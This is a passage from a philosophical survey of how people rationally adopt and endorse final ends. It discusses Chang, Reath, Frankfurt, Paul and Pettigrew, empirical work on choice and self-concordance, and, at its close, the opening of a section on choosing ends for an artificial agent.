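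We can test whether the commitment itself adds a reason. Suppose that on the night of her decision, before she has done any work, Mara could take a pill that would swap her commitment to the book for an equally firm one to the piano. If committing had given her a new reason to write the book, she should have some reason to refuse. She seems to have none, since the piano is just as worthwhile and she would pursue it just as steadily. A year later she would have plenty of reasons to refuse, but they would come from her half-finished draft and the residents looking forward to reading it.

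So Reath's reason of commitment seems to be just Broome's requirement applied to an end with a definite place in a person's plans. Reath explains more fully why people are subject to such requirements, by connecting them with being an agent who directs her own life. But that doesn't make the requirement count in favour of the end.

Neither Reath nor Broome explains what is wrong with the man who abandons every project after a month, since he never has the forbidden combination either. But people may have ordinary practical reasons not to reopen the choice of a project. According to Chang, Scanlon thinks that deciding to adopt an end can create pragmatic reasons not to reconsider it without new information, and Bratman has suggested that an intention can be a reason not to reconsider, because rationality calls for intentions to be fairly stable. If Mara compares the book with the piano every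 evening, she will finish nothing. That gives her a reason to stop comparing them, but no reason to think that the book is the better choice.

### Chang's will-based reasons

Chang makes the bolder claim that a commitment can create a reason that does favour the end. She means an "internal" commitment, which a person can make without anyone else knowing. Her examples include writing a book and learning the piano, but most of her discussion concerns love. Suppose you are seeing Harry, who is in hospital, and his bedpan needs emptying. If you have not committed yourself to him, you may think this is a job for the nurses, but once you have, you may see his need as a reason to do it yourself.

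Chang concludes that committing oneself is willing that some consideration *be* a reason. If Mara committed herself to writing the book, she would intend to write it and also will that the residents' memories be a reason for her to write it. Chang reaches this view by ruling out the alternatives. A commitment can't be a belief or a desire, because people can decide to commit themselves but can't believe or want something just by deciding to. An unhappy wife may also be committed to her husband without any desire to be with him. A commitment can't be an intention either, because intentions impose only requirements of consistency, as the case of the thumb shows.

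Chang compares creating a reason by commitment to giving a word a meaning. A teacher who wants a word for papers that are clear, interesting and insightful can stipulate that "glig" means this, and for her it then does. A fact that is already a reason can become a stronger one through commitment. In Chang's example, someone whose doctor tells her that she is ten pounds overweight already has a reason to cut out sugar, and by committing herself to that reason she adds a further, will-based one.

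Chang thinks ordinary promises don't show that people have this power. If there is a principle that anyone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it, then promising only triggers that principle, just as punching someone triggers a principle about making amends. Promising would be a genuine power only if it also involved willing something to be a reason. When Mara commits herself, her willing, rather than any such principle, makes the memories a new reason.

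If people could create reasons whenever they liked, they could justify anything. Chang therefore holds that some reasons are "given", meaning that they don't depend on the will, and that will-based reasons can exist only where given reasons have run out. She thinks this can happen when the options are on a par or incomparable, as the book and the piano seem to be, or when the given reasons favour one option, but by no definite amount. In the second case a person can still create a reason for the other option, but that reason can't make it the better-supported one. In her later paper, Chang says more broadly that people can create reasons wherever the reasons at stake can't be measured in units on a single scale, which she thinks is nearly always.

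The brother can't make his collection reasonable on this view, because his given reasons favour keeping his savings. But if they favour this by no definite amount, he can narrow the gap by creating some reason to collect the tickets. Chang accepts that even a Mafioso can will himself more reason to shoot his rival in the kneecaps than he had before, though never enough. So she avoids the fourth step of the bootstrapping argument but accepts something like the third. She would say that willing something to be a reason differs from merely intending to act, but that is unlikely to reassure anyone who found the third step incredible.

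Unlike Reath's reasons of commitment, Chang's will-based reasons count in favor of a project when an agent weighs it against alternatives. Suppose that a week after Mara commits herself to the book, the retired musician offers her free piano lessons. On Reath's account, she may reconsider, and if she does, she will find the two projects as closely matched as before, since her commitment adds nothing to the merits of the book. On Chang's account, her commitment adds a reason to write the book. As long as she keeps willing the memories to be a reason, she may have most reason, all things considered, to write it.

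This would solve the problem that the book and the piano posed. Chang's example in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity* is the choice between becoming a philosopher and a trapeze artist.

Suppose someone has investigated two careers thoroughly and is practically certain that her reasons don't settle which to choose. Simply picking one, as a shopper picks a can of soup, would seem a mistake. It seems more appropriate to keep deliberating, even though she has no more reasons to discover. Chang's explanation is that she can still create reasons. On this view, two people can make themselves into different rational agents by creating different reasons, so that one has most reason to spend her weekends at wild parties and the other to stay at home with a book.

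Chang allows that Mara can have given reasons for using her power instead of tossing a coin, since it may be good to control what one has most reason to do. But she denies that Mara can have a reason for willing in favour of the book rather than the piano. She says asking for one would be like asking what reason the teacher had to give "glig" one meaning rather than another. If so, Mara's willing in favour of the book is no better supported than picking it would be, because she has most reason to write the book only after she has put her will behind it.

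### Can the will bind itself?

Some critics deny that people can give themselves reasons by an act of will, as the title of Jason Kay's *The Normative Insignificance of the Will* (2025) suggests. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, grants this power for the sake of argument but doubts that Chang has explained how it works. It must be possible to go wrong by failing to respond to a genuine reason. Yet Chang holds that people can end commitments at will, just as they make them. If Mara's reason exists only as long as she wills it, then when she turns on the television, she may simply have stopped willing it, leaving no reason for her to go against.

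Chang could reply that Mara can go on willing that the memories be a reason and still fail to act on it, just as people often fail to act on other reasons. Chang says that anyone who neglects a reason they have created is open to rational criticism. She also cites Connie Rosati's observation that breaking a promise to oneself to stop smoking is different from changing one's mind about whether to hold oneself to it. A smoker who lights a cigarette and feels that he has let himself down has broken his promise without cancelling it. Mara could be in the same position on her bored Tuesday.

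The reply shows that Mara can act against her commitment, but not that the commitment constrains her much. If she notices the conflict, she can remove it by withdrawing her will, and no will-based reason would then count against withdrawing it. The same problem arises in the earlier example, where she switched from the book to the piano and back and lost the archive's help. A commitment made in March gives her a reason not to switch in April only if she doesn't withdraw it first.

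Schaab proposes that commitment creates a stronger bond, an obligation to oneself, because a person who commits herself holds herself accountable. The proposal builds on Stephen Darwall's work on the demands that people make on one another. In Darwall's example, a man standing on someone's foot has a reason to move because he is causing pain, and also because the other person has the authority to demand it. Schaab thinks that Mara has a similar authority over herself, so she would fail herself if she did not meet her own demand.

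The proposal also restricts what people can commit themselves to, since Darwall holds that such demands are valid only if one could justify them to others. Schaab points out that Chang's view lacks this restriction. In Schaab's example, a woman torn between banking and painting wills that the chance to disappoint poor loan applicants be a reason to become a banker. Banking is a permissible career, and her other reasons don't settle the choice, so on Chang's view this one could. On that view, Mara could likewise will that her rival's discomfort be a reason to write the book, even though her spite failed Reath's test.

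This is a serious difficulty for Chang, but an obligation to oneself seems too strong for a discretionary end. Reath explicitly denies that setting an end creates one. If Mara watches the film on Tuesday, she may be inconsistent and may be annoyed with herself on Wednesday, but it would be odd for her to think that she had wronged anyone. Even if she had such an obligation, she could presumably release herself from it, as an editor can release an author from a promise, and she would then be as free to withdraw as before.

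## How do people come to endorse ends they never chose?

People discover that they already have many of the ends that shape their lives, whereas someone who commits herself to a project knows that she has taken it up. A man may drift into walking every Sunday without ever deciding to, and hardly anyone decides to love a parent or to want to go on living. It isn't obvious what it would mean to endorse such an end, or whether reason has any part in endorsing it.

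### Projects that give a reason to go on

Most desires depend on the person expecting to be alive. Mara wants healthy teeth next year only because she expects to be alive then. Bernard Williams calls a desire categorical if it doesn't depend on this expectation and can itself give someone a reason to stay alive. As *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* explains, a categorical desire is a ground project when it is closely tied to a person's existence, gives meaning to his life and motivates him to go on living. A ground project need not be selfish, and it may be devotion to one other person. It may also conflict radically with morality. Williams thinks that having a character means having such projects.

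Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, objects that Williams has this backward. Only seriously depressed people, he says, need a project to keep them going from one day to the next. Other people already want to live, and they look for worthwhile projects because they would rather not be bored. Nobody asks about a man's projects before agreeing that he had a reason to fight off an attacker.

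Frankfurt is right about the attacker, but he makes Williams sound gloomier than he is. In a passage from the same essay, reprinted in the quotation archive *Bernard Williams*, Williams remarks that one good sign that a life has a point is that the question never comes up, and that the concerns that propel a person can be quite everyday. So both can agree that most people never go looking for a reason to live. They would disagree about a man who lost everything he cared about, although on either view he would not have chosen what kept him going. Williams would expect him to lose his reason for going on, whereas Frankfurt would expect him to want to live anyway and to find something new to do.

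### Caring and volitional necessity

Frankfurt begins with the human ability to step back from one's own desires. He thinks a desire gives someone no reason to act until she accepts it as hers. He imagines a father who loves his son and is horrified by a sudden desire to kill him. According to Frankfurt, the father doesn't have even a weak reason to kill his son, because he refuses to give the desire any place among his priorities.

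Caring about something involves more than accepting a desire. A person who idly wants to flick away a crumb would not mind if the desire vanished. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, feels at fault if she neglects it and tries to revive her desire if it fades. If the walker loses his enthusiasm one winter and plans a new route in the hope of getting it back, he cares about walking. If he does nothing about the loss, he probably only enjoyed it. Frankfurt therefore regards caring as a structure of the will that sustains desires over time, rather than a feeling.

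People cannot always decide what to care about. Frankfurt uses "love" for an involuntary concern for something for its own sake, which no substitute could satisfy. Its object might be a person, a tradition or an ideal unrelated to morality. In his view, love needs no reasons. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love doesn't depend on first judging the children to be exceptionally valuable. Frankfurt holds that love supplies people's final ends, and he calls the constraint it places on people "volitional necessity". A mother under this constraint might be convinced that she ought to give up her child and then find that she can't go through with it.

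An addict who hates his addiction can't stop either, but he gives in against his will. The mother doesn't want to be free of her love, so when it compels her, she still acts by her own will.

Some volitional necessities are nearly universal. People cannot help caring about staying alive, avoiding crippling injury, having some contact with others and escaping endless boredom. Frankfurt uses these to answer Hume's example of a man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. He agrees that the preference breaks no rule of logic, but he calls the man "volitionally irrational" and thinks something would be wrong with anyone who even had to think the choice over.

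This lets Frankfurt criticise only a limited range of final ends. If the man who copies out telephone directories wanted isolation for its own sake, Frankfurt could call him irrational for that, but not for the copying.

Frankfurt also argues that nothing is important in itself.

1. A thing is important only if it makes a difference.
2. Some differences are trivial, so it must make an important difference.
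3. To know whether the thing is important, one must therefore know whether the difference it makes is important, and the same question arises again.
4. The questions stop only at a difference that the person actually cares about.

An intuitionist can accept the first three steps but stop the questions about importance at a different point. If a drug relieves a child's earache, for example, the relief seems to be an important difference whether or not anyone asks what it is important for. Frankfurt needs a separate argument that the questions can stop only at what people care about.

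### Endorsement as having no wish to change

*Freedom as Satisfaction?* (Rostbøll 2004) traces how Frankfurt changed his mind about what it is to endorse a desire. In 1971 he thought that a person endorsed a desire by wanting it to move him to act, which left it unclear where this further desire got its authority. He then proposed that a person endorses a desire by making a decision, much as someone checking a sum stops once she is sure that further checks would give the same answer. But people can make decisions without realising it, including decisions they don't identify with.

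In *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt settled on the view that a person must be satisfied with the desire by which he endorses another. Being satisfied means "simply having no interest in making changes". Because this is the absence of an interest and not a further desire, it needs no higher desire to support it. Reath's reflective satisfaction, by contrast, has to come from scrutiny.

Frankfurt's account suits ends that people never chose. The walker endorses his walking if he is content to be someone who cares about it, even if he never noticed himself doing so. Frankfurt even allows a person to accept his desires in weary resignation. How the person came to have them does not matter. Aristotle thought that people were responsible for their characters because they had helped to form them, but Frankfurt thinks they become responsible by accepting what they find in themselves.

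But people can be content because others have made them so. Suppose Owen Wingrave, who refused to join the army, has a cousin who grew up with the same portraits and speeches. Nobody ever mentioned another career to the cousin. He joined at eighteen, loves the army, and has no interest in changing. On Frankfurt's view, he endorses his career as fully as anyone could.

Rostbøll objects that we also need to know how a person came to be satisfied. Otherwise the satisfied person is too much like what Frankfurt calls a wanton, someone who doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt can reply that the cousin, unlike a wanton, wants to be moved by his love of the army. But if the cousin merely absorbed that wish along with his love of the army, it is hard to see why the wish should make the career more his own.

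Frankfurt is surely right that a desire is not suspect just because it has causes, since Owen's hatred of military life has causes too. But suppose Owen has another cousin in the military, who has listened to Owen's objections, thought about leaving and decided that he would rather stay. Neither cousin wants to change, yet the one who thought about leaving has a better claim to have endorsed his career. A possible test is whether the other would still be content if he understood how his family had made him so. Frankfurt could add this test to his account, but only by giving up the claim that a person's history doesn't matter.

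Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, goes further, arguing that Frankfurt's account fails because it relies on the person's own attitudes to his desires. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* is more sympathetic, and argues that critics who want Frankfurt to supply normative foundations often miss his aim, which was to explain how people can avoid being passive in what they care about. The first cousin's contentment is still awkward for Frankfurt, because it looks like passivity.

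Frankfurt also thinks people need limits on what they can care about, since otherwise their decisions would be arbitrary. *Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* disputes this. Mara's case supports the critics, because she could have cared about either the book or the piano and still had good grounds for rejecting her spite and for turning down the teacher who wanted six hours a day.

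### Standards beyond what we care about

Even if the cousin's devotion is his own, the army may not deserve it, and Herman criticizes Frankfurt along these lines. Reath reports that she takes Frankfurt to build the will out of desires, desires about desires and acts of identification. She calls this bootstrapping, but in a different sense from Bratman's objection about foolish decisions. On Frankfurt's view, something a person cannot stop caring about can give him unconditional reasons even if nothing is objectively valuable. Herman replies that a will is a capacity to respond to standards of value whose authority doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. Without such standards, she thinks, we would have no need to suppose that people had this capacity.

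Frankfurt replies to such critics that his norms are objective in one sense, because people can't change them at will and can be wrong about them. Someone may find that two of his loves conflict, or that he has misunderstood what he loves. He may also have misunderstood himself, as the cousin would if he really loved the company of other soldiers and not soldiering. Once a person has corrected such errors, Frankfurt says, there is nothing else to get right. If two people's loves then put them in conflict, they may have to part or fight.

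But the fact that the cousin can't stop caring about the army only explains why he stays. At sixty he may still wonder whether it was worth forty years. Frankfurt has to interpret this as a question about what else the cousin cares about, whereas Herman can take it literally. This seems to be an advantage of her view, though she then has to explain what standards determine the answer.

Herman holds that only morality supplies standards for ends. Reath doubts this and suggests that we might derive standards for non-moral ends from human nature, together with rational reflection and shared human responses. So one can agree with Herman that caring isn't enough without agreeing that the missing standard is moral.

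Herman also explains how an end that someone merely found in himself can improve. As Reath describes it, a person's natural wish for esteem can change as she comes to see herself as a moral agent, until only proper respect satisfies it. Something similar could happen to the cousin. At eighteen he wants to please his grandfather, and at forty he wants to look after the soldiers he commands. He never chose this new end, but it gives him a much better reason to continue in the same career.

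### What affirming an end adds

Reath allows that the walker can set his end by affirming it. To do this, he must first ask whether his reasons for walking are good ones, using the same constraints Mara used. If they are, he can then commit himself to that end.

On Frankfurt's view, the walker already felt at fault when he neglected something he cared about, even before he made this commitment. The commitment lets him say what the fault is. If he has given walking a settled place among his ends and stays home because of a little drizzle, he fails to do what he still means to do. He may also change the place walking acquired by accident, perhaps deciding that every second Sunday is enough now that his daughter plays football.

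On Reath's account, there are several ways of failing to endorse an end:

- The walker may never ask whether walking is worth his Sundays.
- He may ask and discover that he mainly walks to avoid his wife's parents. If this reason doesn't survive scrutiny and he finds no other, he should give up the end or at least stop counting it as one he endorses.
- He may conclude that he ought to stop and find that he still cares. Walking then goes on guiding his choices without being an end he has set.

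Frankfurt would treat only the last of these as a clear failure, and only if the walker wished he didn't care. The two philosophers disagree most about the first case, which is probably the most common. If someone has never examined how he spends his Sundays and doesn't want to change it, Frankfurt says the walker endorses it, while Reath says he hasn't yet done so. Reath's standard is more demanding, but unlike Frankfurt's, it distinguishes between the two cousins.

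### Goals that people hold for their own reasons

The psychologists Sheldon and Elliot (1999) draw a related distinction in *Goal Striving, Need Satisfaction, and Longitudinal Well-Being*. They call a goal self-concordant if it fits a person's interests and values. They ask people to rate how far they pursue each goal for each of four kinds of reason, then add the ratings for enjoyment and belief in the goal's importance, and subtract those for outside pressure and avoiding guilt or shame. The score doesn't depend on where the goal came from, so if the first cousin believes in the army's importance, he can score as highly as someone who chose the army from a long list.

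Sheldon and Elliot tested their model on three sets of data that followed people over time. People with more self-concordant goals put in more sustained effort, so they were more likely to achieve them, and they gained more in well-being when they succeeded. In *Self-Concordance and Subjective Well-Being in Four Cultures*, Sheldon, Elliot and colleagues (2004) later found that self-concordance was associated with higher well-being in the United States, China, South Korea and Taiwan. The evidence that effort explains the greater progress is less certain. In *Some Goals Just Feel Easier*, Werner and colleagues (2016) found that students made more progress on self-concordant goals because pursuing them felt easier, not because they tried harder.

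These results support the idea that it matters whether people endorse their ends, even if they didn't choose them. They don't show that endorsement causes the benefits, since nobody assigned the goals at random, and a confident or cheerful person might both endorse her goals and achieve them. The questionnaire also doesn't test whether a person's reasons would survive scrutiny, so the man who has spent ten years trying to ruin a former friend might score highly. It therefore can't distinguish Frankfurt's kind of endorsement from Reath's.

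### Does choosing an option make people like it more?

If people come to like whatever they choose, that would help explain how someone gradually comes to endorse an end. In a classic experiment, Brehm (1956) asked more than 200 women to rate household products, let each choose one of two to keep, and then asked for new ratings. He reported in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* that ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one. Many psychologists repeated the experiment and concluded that choosing changes preferences.

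Chen and Risen (2010) showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a toaster and 4 for a kettle, but her ratings are a little erratic and she first gives both a 5. She chooses the toaster because she prefers it. When she rates them again, her answers will on average be closer to 6 and 4. The gap has grown from 0 to about 2, even though the choice only revealed what she already liked. To test this, Chen and Risen had some people give both sets of ratings before they chose. A gap still appeared, and the later choice could not have caused it.

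Later experiments removed this problem. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot and colleagues had people choose between holiday destinations that they believed had flashed past too quickly to see. In fact no destinations had appeared, so existing preferences could not have guided the choice, just as they could not affect how Levitt's coin landed. People still rated a destination more highly after supposedly choosing it, but not when a computer had chosen for them. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman and colleagues, 2021) combined some 40 studies that avoided Chen and Risen's problem, with roughly 2,200 participants, and found a small to moderate average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

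Chen and Risen were right about the older experiments, but choosing something does seem to make people like it somewhat more. This fits Schmidtz's claim that people can grow into an end they picked. It doesn't support the view that rational choice makes an end good, since liking a beach more doesn't make it a better beach. It also doesn't support Chang's view that choosing gives people a new reason, because a Humean can say that it only gives them a stronger desire.

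The finding is more troubling for anyone who relies on later approval. If Mara expects to be content with her book at seventy, part of that contentment may come from having chosen it, and she might have been equally content with the piano. Her approval would then be weak evidence that she chose well. Reath can answer that she must have *reason* to be satisfied, but this makes it more important that she examine the project's merits and not just predict her feelings. Results on kettles and holidays also may not apply to projects that last for years.

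### Children who make things harder for themselves

Chu and Schulz studied people who take up ends with no obvious point. In *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023), they gave four- and five-year-olds tasks that involved fetching or searching for something. The children acted efficiently when they had a practical aim, but put in unnecessary effort when they were playing, much as a child might hop to the door instead of walking. Children of this age also inferred that other people were playing when they saw them act inefficiently.

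The children's behaviour fits Nguyen's description of players who adopt a goal for the sake of the struggle. It also suggests that people can adopt arbitrary ends long before they can ask what kind of person a commitment will have made them by seventy. If so, Reath's procedure can't be how people first come to have discretionary ends, though it may still be how they ought to assess them later. Chu and Schulz suggest that such play may help children learn in the long run, but a child who hops to the door need not be hopping in order to learn. The experiments don't show whether she judges the harder way to be worth taking or just feels like taking it, so both Kantians and Humeans can accept the results.

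## Can one rationally adopt an end whose value one cannot yet judge?

When Mara imagines looking back at seventy, she assumes she will judge her book by roughly the standards she has now. This is reasonable for a local history. Choosing the book may make her like it somewhat more, but it is unlikely to change what she wants from life. A recruit who joins the army at eighteen can't assume this, because twenty years of service may teach him to value obedience. Having a child can change a person's values just as much. In such cases the choice helps form the person who will later judge it, so that person's satisfaction may be poor evidence that the choice was a good one.

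### What a prospective parent cannot know

Ines, a friend of Mara's, is wondering whether to have a first child. She has a willing partner and enough money, and she wants to decide by comparing what her life would be like with a child and without one. The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she can't. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and changes what she most cares about or how she defines herself. Paul's argument, applied to Ines, runs roughly as follows.

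1. To compare the two lives, Ines must know what each would be like for her.
2. She can't know what being a parent is like until she is one, just as nobody can learn from a description what light blue looks like.
3. So she can't imagine life as a parent well enough to give it a value.
4. Becoming a parent will probably also change her preferences, so even if she could give that life a value now, she might value it quite differently later.
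5. Expected utility theory requires a value for every outcome, so Ines can't use it to choose between the two lives in this way.

Ordinary uncertainty is less of a problem than the kind Ines faces, because she can't yet judge the value of what she would gain. A gambler doesn't know how a coin will land, but he knows what he will win if it lands heads.

A woman deciding whether to have a child can ask parents, but Paul thinks they can only tell her what it was like for them. Paul illustrates a further difficulty with an invitation to become a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, including a friend who used to find drinking blood disgusting. But becoming vampires may have changed what they want, so it is hard to know how far to trust their advice.

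Many philosophers reject the second step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who helped raise a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like. Paul replies that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Other critics argue that Ines doesn't need to know what an outcome is like to value it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It would be perfectly rational to look. Paul answers that someone who looks for this reason isn't basing the choice on what the experience will be like. She also thinks an authentic choice must rest on values the person assigns for herself.

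The example of the box shows that a person can choose rationally without knowing what she is choosing will be like. But it only partly helps Ines, because parents' reports vary much more than reports about the box. It also doesn't address the fourth step. Even if most parents say they are happy, Ines may wonder whether she should be guided by preferences she doesn't yet have.

### Choosing in order to find out

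Paul's own solution is that Ines should ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become, rather than try to predict how good that life would be. Paul calls this discovery revelation. Ines can know now whether she wants it, so she can choose rationally without judging the value of a life she can't imagine.

Curiosity is a good reason for Mara to take a month of piano lessons, but it is a strange reason to have a child because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it leaves out any concern for the child. Paul can reply that this is a moral objection, and that it applies equally to having a child for one's own happiness. But her proposal also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as emigrating and joining the army, since both offer a discovery. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that it provides no way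 to value one discovery above another. Going to prison would also teach Ines what a new experience is like and who she would become. If she would rather discover parenthood than prison, she must already have some view about which life is better.

### Choosing on behalf of several selves

Richard Pettigrew writes that he has struggled for more than a decade over whether to adopt a child. He thinks a person can keep expected utility theory if she changes whose utilities she uses. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) treats a person as a group of her past, present and future selves. Her present self decides on behalf of the group, like the chief executive of a company.

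She uses her present beliefs to judge how likely each outcome is, including how likely her values are to change. The utility of an outcome is then a weighted average of the utilities that her different selves give it. With three selves, this is

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + w₃U₃,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are at least zero and add up to one. She chooses the option with the highest expected utility on this measure.

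Pettigrew's example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work in conservation. She values independence, and police work would give her little of it. But she has read psychological studies suggesting that police officers come to value conformity, so she expects to like the job once it has changed her. Conservation would leave her values as they are. The table gives Pettigrew's numbers for how much each self values the two careers, and the result with two sets of weights.

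| Career | Past self | Present self | Future self in that career | Equal weights | Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, Aneri should join the police. If she gives her present self three times as much weight as each of the others, she should choose conservation. In general, if her future self as a police officer has weight w, police work scores 2(1 − w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w. This is more than 6 only if w is greater than a quarter.

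### What fixes the weights?

Pettigrew argues that rationality doesn't require equal weights, even if they look fair, because they make it too easy to give up one's values. Suppose someone lives in an oppressive society. If she works to improve it, her past, present and future selves will each value the result at 4. If she learns to accept it instead, her past and present selves will value the result at 2, but her future self will value it at 9. Equal weights favour acceptance, which averages 4.3 against 4. Pettigrew finds this intolerable. Even in less extreme cases, he thinks, people may reasonably suspect that someone who so readily swaps her values for more convenient ones has sold out.

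He suggests that a person should give more weight to the selves with whom she has closer connections, an idea he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Two selves may be connected by shared memories, beliefs or values, or because one benefited from the other's sacrifices. If Aneri's younger self gave up years of weekends to study ecology, Aneri may owe that self some weight. She may give less weight to her future self in the police, because that self would have quite different values.

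But Pettigrew thinks that these considerations seldom require particular weights, and that the few constraints are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones. Aneri could decide that she feels rather distant from her future self in the police and give it a weight of 0.2, or that she feels somewhat closer and give it 0.3, and her choice of career depends on which weight she uses. The formula shows that she has to decide how much it matters that she would come to like police work, but it doesn't settle the question. Someone who already leans towards conservation can easily find a weight that favours it.

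The numbers must also be on a common scale. If the future police officer is merely more emphatic than Aneri is now, the officer's 18 might correspond to Aneri's current 9. Police work would then average 4.3 and lose even with equal weights. Paul objects that selves are hard to compare in this way, and that Pettigrew treats a person's future self too much like somebody else.

Pettigrew himself raises another difficulty, using an example in which he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he describes the outcome simply as becoming her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he distinguishes between Sophie growing up introverted and growing up extroverted, adopting scores 0, although he hasn't changed his mind about anything. He recommends describing outcomes in enough detail that further detail wouldn't change how one values them. If Paul is right, Ines can't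 describe parenthood in that much detail.

### Getting there by degrees

Aneri and Ines seem to face a single leap from one set of values to another. Callard thinks people usually acquire new values more gradually, through what she calls aspiration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur but can't yet taste what connoisseurs taste. She acts on "proleptic" reasons, provisional reasons that point towards a good she grasps only dimly and indirectly.

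Suppose Mara's piano teacher plays her two recordings of a sonata and says one is much better. Mara can't hear the difference, but she practises partly to learn to hear it. She knows this reason is incomplete and expects to understand it better later. Schmidtz also allows people to choose an end partly for reasons they expect to develop, but Callard's aspirant, like Mara, already acts on an imperfect version of those reasons. Callard thinks parenthood is less sudden than Paul suggests, because people often spend years thinking and learning about it before they decide.

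Aspiration seems to describe Mara's first year at the piano better than curiosity or a weighted average does, but it is less help to her in deciding which aspirations to trust. A man drawn into a sect may also begin with a dim sense that its members understand something he doesn't. After each meeting he sees a little more of what they see in it, and counts each change in himself as progress. Aspiration explains how a person can reasonably begin before she fully understands an end, but her later appreciation doesn't prove that the end was worth understanding.

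Ullmann-Margalit is more pessimistic about big decisions, which change the core of a person and can't be undone. According to the encyclopedia, she thinks nobody can make such decisions rationally, in the sense of finding the best option. If Ines chooses by her present values, she takes for granted one of the two sets of values she is choosing between. People can still act reasonably by making the change less abrupt and keeping a way back. For example, a couple might live together before they marry.

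Small steps let people gather evidence while they can still use it. Ines could look after her nephew for a month, but nobody can have a child on a trial basis. The steps may also change the person taking them. After three years together, one partner may no longer miss the solitude she once thought essential. She would then decide whether to marry using different values from those she had at the start.

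The danger is greater for someone who drifts into a big change without ever deciding to than for someone who faces a single large choice and so has an occasion to object. As she drifts, each step can seem sensible by the standards she has when she takes it, even though at the start she would have rejected the life the steps lead to.

### Approval that the end itself produces

Suppose Ines expects that she would be satisfied as a parent and just as satisfied without children. Both lives then pass Hill's test, as Reath develops it. Two options can both pass without this being a problem for the test, as Mara's two projects did. But Mara could see the merits of each project before she started. Ines's two lives may both pass only because people tend to adapt to whatever life they lead. In that case, the test doesn't show whether either life is worth choosing.

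Pettigrew illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Harman. Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would remove that risk. Yet if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she will be glad she didn't wait. This is plainly a bad reason not to wait, because she would have become just as attached to a child conceived later.

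Pursuing an end can also lead a person to disapprove of it. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, has an idea for a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. If later regret were decisive, both choices would be wrong. Hill's test works better here than simply predicting regret, because it also covers the kind of person someone becomes through the choice. Cheragh might think poorly of her novel and still be satisfied that writing it had made her a better judge of novels.

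When adopting an end would itself lead a person to approve of it later, one remedy is to require her approval beforehand as well. Hill's test already requires this, since a person must be able to justify the end to herself now. Deborah can't justify conceiving right away. Parfit's young Russian socialist is due to inherit large estates and fears that he will lose his ideals, and he can't justify the life of a contented landowner either.

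Approving of a choice both before and after making it may still not be enough. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines someone who values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts a child, his values will change, and he will value the two lives at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but he will end up with a life he values at 12 when he could have kept one he valued at 120. Hill's test might rule out this choice, since someone can prefer his life to the alternative without being satisfied with it.

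Pettigrew's weighted average also ranks remaining childless above adopting a child, by 120 to 99, if the man gives his present self a weight of three quarters and his future self a weight of one quarter.

In a companion example, however, the same weights let an option win because of the approval it would itself produce. The man now values life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8, but he would value parenthood at 128 once he had adopted. Adopting therefore scores 38, and it wins unless he gives his future self a weight of a thirtieth or less. Pettigrew accepts this result, but it means that a way of life can win largely by making people love it enough, which the sect might also do. Giving less weight to selves with very different values would reduce the problem. But the distance between two sets of values doesn't show whether a person has been educated or indoctrinated, so this change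 would also count against Mara, who hopes that the piano will change what she values in music.

Reath's requirement to give weight to other people's judgements offers a further check, since some of those people won't have gone through the same change. A recruit could talk to soldiers' families and to people who left the army, and Ines could talk to people who decided against children, whose satisfaction doesn't depend on having made her choice. But they may have adapted to their own lives, and if Paul is right, those who have never been parents don't know what being a parent is like.

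Perhaps the most useful repair is to ask what the later approval would rest on. Ines can already see the point of loving a child and helping someone to grow up. If she expects to be satisfied for those reasons, her expectation supports having a child. It gives little support if she expects only that she would get used to being a parent, or that she wouldn't exchange her own child for another. Asking this lets her discount approval that she would feel whatever the merits of the end. But it can't help her assess merits she can't yet appreciate, so for those she has to rely on testimony and whatever she can learn by small steps, and accept a larger risk than Mara takes with her book.

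With these repairs, the procedure can still help people find good reasons. The repairs do less to support Reath's stronger claim that an end is worthwhile because a person would be reflectively satisfied with it. He has to exclude satisfaction that the end produces regardless of its merits, so he needs to say which changes in a person improve her judgment and which impair it. His constraints don't settle this if people whom the end has changed still disagree with those it hasn't, even though both deliberate carefully.

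## Should an artificial agent be given ends, or a way of choosing them?

Suppose the town archive that offered to transcribe Mara's interviews uses a program to do it. The program finishes by midnight, and the archive's computers stand idle until morning. The program's designers could fill those hours by giving it a fixed end, such as transcribing as many old recordings as possible. They could instead give it a higher-order objective, a rule that scores possible projects and has the program take up the highest-scoring one. Or they could give it a procedure for deliberating about projects, like the one Mara used for her evenings.

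The designers want to know in advance what the program will do, and they want someone to be able to correct it if they have chosen its ends badly. These wishes can conflict, because an end that never changes is predictable but can't be corrected if it was a mistake.

### Can a machine have any end at all?

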